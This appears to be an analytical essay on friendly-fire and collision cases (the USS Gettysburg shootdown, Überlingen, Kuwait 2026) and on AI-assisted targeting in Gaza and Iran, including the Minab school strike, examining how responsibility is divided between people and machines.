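Several watchstanders told investigators that the ship's IFF often failed. Old replies stayed on the screen, replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode, did not appear, and other replies did not match the tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships pool sensor data. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives an average of 11 breakdowns a day in the ship's identification systems. At that rate, there would be roughly one every two hours, so any team starting a watch should have expected trouble. However,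 the figure is second-hand, and the article gives Zulu time as local time.

The Navy knew about some of these problems well before December. Early in the deployment, which began in September, it identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets *Gettysburg* share tracks and identities with other units, according to a Business Insider report that Ubiratã Online republished.

At least one fault was not unique to this ship. A surface warfare officer told reporters that the IFF interoperability problem existed "across the board", and that the Navy had found several software problems in Aegis that put crews at risk in combat. More than 30 Navy warships had taken part in these operations. The Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis after the shootdown.

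The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the incident, but it also lists the malfunction of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the Hawkeye's radar trouble among the causes. The passages it quotes from the investigation leave little doubt that faulty equipment contributed. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the deficiencies meant the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and might misidentify them (*Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*).

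A fault can also keep friendly fire from hitting its target. In February 2024, a German warship in the same campaign mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone, but the missiles did not reach it because the ship's radar system malfunctioned.

### What the crews and staffs did

The equipment failed to identify the two jets but, as far as the public accounts show, did not recommend firing at them. The crew inferred from what they expected to see that the jets were missiles. Those expectations came largely from poor planning and communication.

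*Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Navy had planned a ten-day exercise for the group to sail together, but cut it to two days because it was short of refuelling ships on the US East Coast. A strike group official told investigators that they just moved down the list, and nobody had a chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

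Although *Gettysburg* was responsible for the group's air defence, it took no part in planning the 21 December attack on the Houthis. Its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. The air wing's briefing on air defence had not been fully approved and had not reached every unit involved. A crew that expects jets to return at a certain time and place has a reason to doubt a missile warning there, even if the system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) has failed. *Gettysburg*'s crew did not have that reason for doubt, although the jets were heading for the carrier, where friendly aircraft were most likely to be.

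The crew did not properly report the equipment faults up the chain of command, and the new watch did not know about the IFF failure. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The crew treated the lack of a signal from a broken system as evidence, whereas Skitka's students followed a recommendation. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) says investigators criticised people up and down the chain for relying too much on the ship's technology and for missing warning signs or not voicing concerns.

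The Navy expects watchstanders to provide "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly when they think a colleague or superior is wrong. Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not provide that backup. They also thought that physical and psychological factors, perhaps including fatigue, might have impaired the watchstanders' understanding. Both findings can be true, because the members of a group can have the necessary information between them without any one tired person putting it together.

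### The captain's share of the blame

Investigators found that Hodges's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also found that action at several levels could have prevented it, but they blamed him most heavily.

There is a good case for that judgment. Hodges had the authority to hold fire, and his displays had not shown the contacts as missiles. He had objected to the strike group sending more jets to defend the ships, so he knew about them and had a particular reason to ask whether all of them were back. The investigators also thought he could have understood and mitigated the ship's faulty equipment and its watchstanders' lack of proficiency. If captains could excuse a shootdown by pointing to a broken IFF, they would have less reason to find out that it was broken. Unlike a Patriot operator with a minute to judge a symbol,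 Hodges was also responsible for preparing his ship beforehand.

But much of what led him to fire was outside his control. He did not write the Aegis software, cancel most of the joint exercise or decide how long his ship would operate away from the carrier. The investigators wrote that earlier decisions "both in and beyond his control" had constrained him. They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged him by the information available to him, which may include facts that were somewhere on the ship but never reached him. Hawley's complaint of hindsight bias in the Patriot case partly applies here too.

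Other people could also have acted. The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the shot at the second jet, which is a demanding standard if he had only about a minute. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, took responsibility, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, considering the state of its equipment and its proficiency. He was under no time pressure when he decided to rely on this ship and crew in combat, and he had far more room to decide differently than anyone at a console that night.

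Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits the Navy's press summary better than it fits Hodges. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, and does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis. Someone who read only that summary would think the equipment was sound and people had failed. But officials told reporters about the software problems and the $55 million on the day it was released, so the Navy did not entirely hide the technology's part. Hodges had too much authority over his ship to count as an operator with little control. More accurately, he made a serious mistake that other people had made much more likely.

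It is unclear whether the Navy dismissed Hodges, though many reports suggest that it did. Air Force Times and TWZ say that the Navy relieved him of command in January 2025, which sounds like a dismissal. But a departing captain is also "relieved" in an ordinary handover, and The Washington Times says that Hodges left after a standard two-year tour. When the Navy removed the *Truman*'s captain after a collision in February 2025, it publicly cited a loss of confidence in his ability to command. It is not known to have said this about Hodges.

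The other penalties are secret. A senior official said the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The measures ranged from making people requalify for their watch duties to proceedings under military law. The official felt no obligation to "publish those results to the world". The Navy did not release how many people it disciplined after the deployment's four accidents, WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025) reported. Officers may deserve some privacy, but unless the Navy releases at least the ranks and the penalties, nobody outside it can tell whether it punished the watchstanders more severely than the people who sent them to sea with faulty equipment.

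The companies that maintain Aegis seem to have fared well. The official who announced the $55 million described it as the Navy's investment and praised the Navy's "industry partners" for correcting the software quickly. There is no public account of whether any of them paid part of the cost.

The public also learned the basic facts slowly. Fortune (2024) reported that CENTCOM first said the jet had just taken off from the carrier, although it was returning. CENTCOM's initial statement did not mention the second or third aircraft. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in January 2025 the Navy had three reviews under way, into the incident, the strike group's forces and the safety lessons. Accounts by the aircrew reached social media through a third party. Investigators found that the aviators were upset that nobody seemed to be held accountable or to be preventing a repeat. The Navy released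 the redacted investigation in December 2025, almost a year after the shootdown, and announced 15 training initiatives at the same time.

### Three jets over Kuwait, 2026

During an Iranian attack on the morning of 2 March 2026, amid the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. After the Patriot shootdowns and *Gettysburg*, it was natural to suspect an automated missile system. A New Lines Magazine commentary that mentions those earlier cases is titled *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

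By 3 March, people familiar with the incident suspected that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the US F-15s, and no longer considered missiles from the ground the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that a single pilot had mistakenly fired three missiles, NDTV reported in *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*.

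If that is right, a person made the decision, and he may have been able to see the jets. Unverified footage suggests that the Kuwaiti pilot was within visual range of at least one of them. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026), which described the footage, left open whether he attacked deliberately or by mistake. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly IFF reply should then identify the aircraft by sight. He thought an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. He added that even a silent transponder would not justify firing unless the jet showed hostile intent.

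A machine may still have contributed to the mistake. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, but it is unclear whether the F-15Es had theirs switched on or what the Kuwaiti pilot's equipment showed. Kuwaiti radar had detected the jets approaching while Kuwaiti forces were on edge, according to a Wall Street Journal source cited in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S*. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. If a controller mistook the radar contacts for Iranian aircraft and told the pilot, the pilot could have set out expecting an enemy. No public evidence shows that this happened, and fear or confusion alone could explain the mistake.

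Figures from the US Congressional Research Service confirm that the three jets were lost to friendly fire, as Valduga (2026) reported on 24 September in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação*. But nearly seven months after the incident, there was still no known official explanation of why the pilot fired.

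## The Überlingen collision, 2002: when crews must obey the machine

At 11.35 p.m. on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people aboard died: the two DHL pilots and 69 people on the Tupolev, most of them schoolchildren on their way to Spain. Both aircraft carried a working collision-avoidance computer. The Tupolev's computer instructed the crew to climb, but they descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. They would probably have lived if they had obeyed the computer, so the case differs from that of the Patriot crews of 2003, who killed allied airmen because they trusted a machine.

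### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works without help from the ground. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, describes it as a last line of defence for when other safeguards have failed. The computer sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before each reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply itself contains the altitude. Every second, the computer estimates how soon the two aircraft will be closest:

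time to closest approach ≈ distance / closing speed

At high altitude, if that time falls below 48 seconds and the predicted vertical gap is too small, the crew hears "traffic, traffic". This is only a warning, and pilots should look for the other aircraft without manoeuvring. If the time falls below 35 seconds, the computer issues an order such as "climb, climb", formally called a resolution advisory. At Überlingen the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart at that point and closing at about 710 knots, which gives a time of 36 seconds, and they collided 36 seconds later.

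The two computers coordinate their orders by radio, so that one crew climbs while the other descends. They avoid orders that would make the flight paths cross. The Tupolev was about 50 feet higher than the DHL Boeing 757, so its crew got the order to climb. TCAS does not fly the aircraft, so a pilot has to switch off the autopilot, begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, the computer orders a rate of 2,500.

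### The last minute

Swissinfo reported that Peter Nielsen was the only controller on duty at Skyguide, the Swiss company responsible for that airspace. His colleague had gone to rest, as controllers there had done on quiet nights for years. Nielsen was covering two workstations and two radio frequencies, and was busy with a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. Technicians working on the radar system had left it without its visual conflict warning, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not know it was off. The telephones were also failing. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens and tried eleven times to call him.

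The BFU reconstructed the rest from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic". |
| 43 | Nielsen begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend 1,000 feet quickly because of crossing traffic. |
| 36 | As he finishes, the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The DHL captain obeys within about two seconds. |
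| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb. The captain answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 29 | Nielsen repeats his instruction. |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster, and its captain does. |
| 13 | The DHL crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio. Nielsen does not hear it. |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot again points this out. |
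| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for more than a minute. When Nielsen told them to descend because of traffic, it seemed to them that he had seen the same danger and found a way to avoid it, and the captain ordered the descent before Nielsen had finished speaking. The BFU assumes that they would have obeyed TCAS if he had not spoken first. The copilot who objected had no duties on this flight and was sitting behind the pilots, while the captain was the airline's chief pilot.

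No one knows why the captain followed the controller's instruction rather than TCAS's. The BFU suggests that he trusted controllers, doubted that TCAS entitled him to disobey one, or did not know that the other crew would normally receive the opposite order. Nielsen also told him the traffic was to his right, when it was to his left, so he probably searched the wrong part of the sky.

Nielsen did not know what the computers had ordered, because TCAS did not transmit its orders to the ground. His radar refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. By then he had seen the Tupolev start down, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

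### Why one crew's obedience was not enough

A rough calculation shows how the outcome depended on both crews. Suppose that an aircraft which manoeuvres does so for 30 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Then

vertical gap = | 50 + 30 × (*v*ᴛ − *v*ʙ) | feet,

where *v*ᴛ and *v*ʙ are the vertical speeds of the Tupolev and the Boeing in feet per second, positive for a climb. If both crews obey TCAS, the gap is 1,550 feet. If the Tupolev stays level and the Boeing descends, it is 800. If the Tupolev descends and the Boeing stays level, it is 700. If both descend, it is still only 50 feet, which a slight difference in their rates of descent can close.

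Nielsen's instruction was therefore late but not wrong in itself. It would have kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing had stayed level, as he expected. The TCAS order to the Boeing crew was also sound, and the BFU concluded that they reacted correctly. But that order relied on the Tupolev climbing, and the Tupolev crew were following Nielsen's instruction to descend.

TCAS version 7, which both aircraft carried, could reverse its orders if at least nine seconds had passed since the original order and at least four remained. The Tupolev also had to be more than 100 feet below the Boeing, which never happened because the two descended at almost the same rate. The designers had set these limits to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less.

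Eurocontrol's *Safety Flash* (2002), a bulletin from the European air traffic organisation, describes other encounters in which a controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions. In one, an Airbus A321 crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS order to climb, and passed a Boeing 737 with 100 feet of vertical separation. In another, both crews obeyed TCAS, although a controller had cleared one of them to do the opposite, and they passed 1,020 feet apart. These cases show that the conflict at Überlingen was not unique, but Eurocontrol chose them to make a point, so they do not show how often disobeying TCAS leads to a near miss.

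### A near miss in Japan and contradictory manuals

On 31 January 2001, seventeen months before Überlingen, the same conflict between a controller and TCAS almost caused a far larger disaster. A Japanese controller noticed that a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 were on a collision course near Yaizu. He told the 747 to descend just as TCAS ordered it to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10 and thought the controller's instruction would work. Eurocontrol's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) recounts how both aircraft descended towards each other until the pilots swerved at the last moment. They missed by an estimated 130 feet, with 677 people aboard the two aircraft. The sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously.

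The Japanese investigators concluded that the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) were not clear enough, and the rules were still unclear when the Tupolev took off. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement, while a warning never to manoeuvre against TCAS appeared in an annex of mainly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots not to delay in responding to it. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as a main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order.

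Officials argued about these texts within days of the collision. In DW's *Air Traffic Review Exposes Fatal Flaws* (2002), John Law of Eurocontrol said ICAO had sent guidance to all states in 1997. Yuri Tarshin of the Russian transport ministry disputed his account and said no document obliged pilots to obey the computer in every case. An ICAO spokesman told AIN for *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* that no international standard covered a conflict between TCAS and a controller, although proposed training objectives advised pilots to follow TCAS. Tarshin was right about binding international rules, and Law was right that guidance existed. But the Tupolev crew's airline manual prohibited what they did, which weakens Tarshin's defence of them. Reconciling such passages in half a minute is a lot to expect of a crew, especially without practice. The Tupolev's pilots had never trained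 with TCAS in a simulator. The DHL pilots had, but their exercises did not include a controller contradicting TCAS.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the TCAS order. It also identified two underlying causes. The rules were contradictory, and management had for years tolerated having one controller on duty at night.

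ICAO then amended its rules. Pilots must now follow a TCAS order even if a controller contradicts it or they believe they can see the other aircraft, unless doing so would clearly endanger their own. Eurocontrol makes a strong technical argument for this. TCAS updates its information every second, while a controller's radar took 4 to 10 seconds or, in Nielsen's case, longer. TCAS can also receive altitudes in steps of 25 feet instead of 100. Europe and other regions have since required version 7.1, which can reverse an order in encounters like the one near Yaizu, giving a crew that obeys a better chance if the other crew does not.

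### The controller and his managers

A Russian man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision later killed Nielsen, according to AVweb's *Four Managers at Swiss ATC Facility Convicted of Manslaughter*. The BFU had interviewed Nielsen four times and saw no reason to doubt his general competence. It thought he had set the wrong priorities, and that a controller could normally have handled three aircraft safely. But he had not drawn up the rota, switched off the warning or disabled the telephones.

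In September 2007, a court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four Skyguide employees of manslaughter and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended sentences of 12 months. The fourth convicted employee, who had been in charge of the maintenance work, received a fine of 13,500 Swiss francs and 90 days in jail, according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007). The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* puts the fine at 150 francs. The court probably imposed no jail term but 90 daily fines of 150 francs, which total 13,500 francs and are a normal penalty in Switzerland.

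Reuters (2007) reported that the defendants largely blamed Nielsen. The judge, Rainer Hohler, answered that all three managers had the authority to keep two controllers at work, and that a ban on coffee breaks would have been enough. He also refused to excuse any of them on the ground that someone else could have prevented the disaster. The Independent reported that the court acquitted the controller who had been on his break.

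The defence tried to make Nielsen what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but the court refused. No court had convicted anyone over the Patriot shootdowns, where design, training and command decisions mattered just as much. At Skyguide, however, the managers' failure was easy to identify because a second controller should have been in the room. Responsibility for the contradictory TCAS rules was spread far more widely. All eight defendants worked for Skyguide, so the trial did not settle who should answer for those rules.

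### When a duty to obey is justified

The BFU thought pilots should in principle have the final decision, but saw no practical use for that freedom here, because a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS can give. At night, with the aircraft closing at 710 knots, neither crew could judge the other's height by eye until the last few seconds. This is a good argument for obeying TCAS, but not for obeying every machine that has better information than its operator. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and no better information than their console gave them, and that information was wrong. Requiring crews to obey a machine is justified only under further conditions, most of which weapon systems do not meet.

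TCAS only has to work out where another aircraft is going, not whose it is or what its pilot intends, because the right response is always to stay away from it. An air-defence console has to distinguish friends from enemies, and a targeting list may depend on judgements about who a person is and what he has done. Defence against ballistic missiles comes closest to TCAS because the missiles have a distinctive speed and path, but in 2003 a Patriot battery still reported a missile that did not exist.

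The logic must also have worked reliably in conditions like those in which people will depend on it. Civil aircraft encounter each other under similar rules every day, and investigators can compare the recordings afterwards to see what TCAS ordered and whether it worked. War provides fewer comparable cases, and the enemy has good reason to make them misleading. Hawley noted that tests of newer Patriot software still produced errors.

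TCAS relies on an exchange of data in which each aircraft reports its own altitude and the two computers coordinate their orders. If the other aircraft's transponder is off or faulty, TCAS cannot detect it and issues no order, which leaves the crew without protection. The Patriot computer instead treated the Tornado's lack of a reply as a sign that it was hostile, which gave the crew a reason to attack. People on a targeting list take no part in any such exchange and usually cannot correct a mistake about themselves.

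The most important condition is that the orders move people apart. FlightGlobal reports Eurocontrol's advice that even an order that turns out to be unnecessary preserves separation. The crew then returns to its assigned altitude. A mistaken manoeuvre may injure passengers or bring the aircraft close to a third one, but most such mistakes can be reversed, unlike a mistaken order to fire once the missile has hit.

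By this standard, a duty to obey a console's order to hold fire would be easier to defend than a duty to obey its order to shoot. A valid friendly IFF reply comes from a cooperating source, as TCAS data do, and obedience keeps the two sides apart. But a crew that wrongly holds fire may die, as sailors did on the *Stark*.

The case for obeying a machine is weakest for targeting lists. TCAS leaves pilots no time to consult anyone, so its designers wanted them to act first and explain afterwards. When an armed force draws up a list hours or days before an attack, its staff have time to look for other evidence. If they run short of time, it is usually because of how many targets their commanders want them to approve.

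## Target lists produced with AI in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used software to help choose whom and what to attack. Staff produce a list of people or places, commanders approve it, and aircrews or ships' crews launch the weapons. Israeli intelligence officers have said that in Gaza they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving it. In Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school, and officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation blame old records, haste and too much reliance on AI.

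### From data to a ranked list

A decision-support system for targeting gathers records such as satellite images, intercepted calls, phone locations and old target files. It then matches records that seem to concern the same person or place, a step called data fusion. A mistake here can attach one man's calls to another man's name. The software may also score each possible target and drop those below a threshold that someone has set. It ranks the rest by their importance to the commander's plan and may add coordinates.

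The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which reports a Bloomberg investigation. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all helped take a target from nomination to attack. Maven now sits between the first intelligence and the later reviews.

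People can intervene at each stage, but some can do much more than others. The analyst who maintains a target's record can correct it before any software uses it. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many doubtful cases go through. An imagery specialist can compare the record with a recent photograph. A lawyer told that a building is a naval headquarters can judge whether that would make it a lawful target, but cannot tell from the description that it has become a school. A commander can reject a target or ask for more evidence, while the launch crew may have little more than coordinates.

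Checking a target list requires evidence from outside it. The second operator at a Patriot console saw the same display as the first, and a commander who reads only the system's summary has the same problem: he can approve or reject a target, but he has no means of finding a mistake. He also cannot choose an option that the software has already filtered out, a problem described as the "triage trap" in an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. A lawful strike may still be unwise, according to the essay. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether the force should carry it out.

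### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. He had interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. No outside body is known to have examined the software, so their accounts are unverified testimony.

According to the officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on features they shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were correct. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army allowed them to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

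One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, got through dozens a day, and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could not catch a man whom the software had listed by mistake. The officers said the wrongly listed men included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. One officer said superiors kept demanding more targets and shouted at the staff. Another program alerted officers when a listed man entered his family's home, where the army often bombed him. Two of the officers said that early in the war the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

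If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. But the error rate probably changed with the threshold, because a lower threshold adds people about whom the evidence is weaker. Accuracy measured on one version of the list may therefore not apply to a longer one. At 20 seconds each, one person could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

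The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. In a statement published by The Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. This contradicts the officers' description of Lavender, but not necessarily their account of how they worked, because staff under pressure can skip a required examination. The officers' accounts deserve some weight because they describe their own conduct unfavourably, but six people's accounts cannot show how the whole army worked. Hehir (2026) also writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on a target, but her article argues for binding rules on such systems and offers no separate evidence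 for the claim.

If the officers are right, the software supplied the names, while people chose the threshold, dropped the requirement to look at the underlying intelligence and decided how many bystanders they were willing to kill. The staff who approved the names resemble operators in a moral crumple zone, with formal power over each decision but little practical means of making a good one. Yet they had more freedom than the Patriot crews, because spending another ten minutes on a name would not have put their own lives in immediate danger.

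### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

CENTCOM claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. This count comes from one side in the war and does not show how many of the targets planners had identified correctly.

The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the software's part in the planning. Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied precise coordinates. The American version runs partly on Anthropic's language model, Claude. Two people familiar with the combined system told the Post that it had turned weeks of battle planning into planning done during operations. The public accounts do not separate Claude's work from the rest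 of Maven's, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model proposed targets itself or, for instance, only summarised reports for the people who did.

CENTCOM's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" but said humans would always decide what to shoot and when. A former senior defence official told the Post that approval usually comes from a three-star commander, after legal review. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but a strike that a commander approved from a Maven list would not obviously break that rule, even if he had reviewed very little. The Trump administration called the company's restrictions a "supply chain risk" and was replacing Claude with rival tools. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post.

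### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base and had once been part of the same compound. Parents were on their way to collect their children because the bombing had started. One father, who lost two sons aged seven and eight, told the Post that he was waiting at the door when the explosion threw him backwards.

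Most of the published death tolls depend on Iranian officials. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died, a figure Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* but could not confirm. Iranian state media later reported at least 175 dead. The number 168 also recurs, but not always for the same group. An Iranian justice official quoted in the Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime* gave it as the total for children and teachers, while a later state media count listed 168 children and 14 teachers. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, an Iranian-American journalist said in March that nobody outside the regime had confirmed any figure.

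Reporters for Drop Site News have since interviewed teachers, parents and first responders. They counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The two counts nearly agree, so the safest statement is that the airstrike killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children.

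President Trump first suggested that Iran itself had struck the school. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg, and a preliminary military inquiry found the same by early March. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither accepted blame directly nor released any formal findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, and that aides to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had not given a cause, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying The Atlantic.

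Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, who agree that the records were old. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that the coordinates came from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The agency keeps a database of thousands of potential targets and assigns an office to keep each entry current. Satellite images show that by early 2016 a wall separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrances. By 2018, commercial images showed painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

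A small chance of change each year makes an old record much less reliable. Suppose, with an invented figure, that 3 per cent of listed sites change their use in any year and nobody updates the records. Then

share of records that are wrong after *t* years = 1 − 0.97ᵗ,

which is 3 per cent after one year and about 26 per cent after ten. If the software ranks a target only by the military importance of what the record describes, the old entry ranks as high as a fresh one. No public account explains whether Maven's ranking allowed for the age of the data.

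The accounts conflict on what the planners thought they were hitting. One person told the Post that the building was on the list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Relying on such a report is a different error from relying on a building's outdated label, and it suggests that somebody had considered the site more recently. Both errors could have occurred if planners applied a report about the base to the whole of the old compound, but that is a guess.

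The mission, which published its findings on 17 September, called the strike an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It thought the failure to verify the target was reckless rather than merely negligent, because the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, written for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, says the mission found that the United States "intentionally" targeted the school building. That word misleads readers who don't know that an attacker can aim at a building deliberately while being reckless about what is inside it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Whether any individual committed a crime is a separate question.

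### How much of the error came from AI

There is no public evidence that Maven or Claude first identified the site as a target. The United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades, and the former defence official who spoke to the Post would have been surprised if the site was not already on a list. People entered the site's record and failed to update it. Staff then entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven may therefore have given the wrongly classified site a higher priority or moved it through the process faster, but it probably did not cause the original mistake.

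Officials in the investigation told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding problems in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the staff expected Maven to check the data and Palantir expected the staff to do it, nobody was checking it. *Gettysburg*'s crew had made a similar mistake about their IFF.

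The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a different version from CNN's sources. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, the officials chose speed despite a warning, which is more blameworthy than wrongly expecting a warning that never came. The two versions may concern different software or different people, and only the unreleased report is likely to settle this.

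The Express Tribune (2026) reported that officials in the investigation considered human error more likely than a technological malfunction. AI could still have played a part. The Patriot software that labelled a Tornado as a missile had not malfunctioned either, and software that works as intended can still lead people to check less than they would with a paper file. To tell whether that happened here, investigators would need to know what the approving commander saw on the screen, how long he looked at it and whether anyone opened a recent photograph. None of this is public, and neither is the commander's name. Good records may not exist, since the Pentagon has said it could not determine whether some earlier strikes in Iraq had involved AI, according to Hehir.

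### How much time a check needs

The time available for each target depends on the number of targets and reviewers:

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × 1,440 / targets per day,

since a day has 1,440 minutes. The staffing figures in the table are invented, because CENTCOM has not published its own. They assume 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one reviewer for each target and eight-hour shifts without breaks.

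| Reviewers always on duty | Total staff needed | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 86 seconds |
| 3 | 9 | 4.3 minutes |
| 10 | 30 | 14.4 minutes |
| 42 | 126 | about 1 hour |

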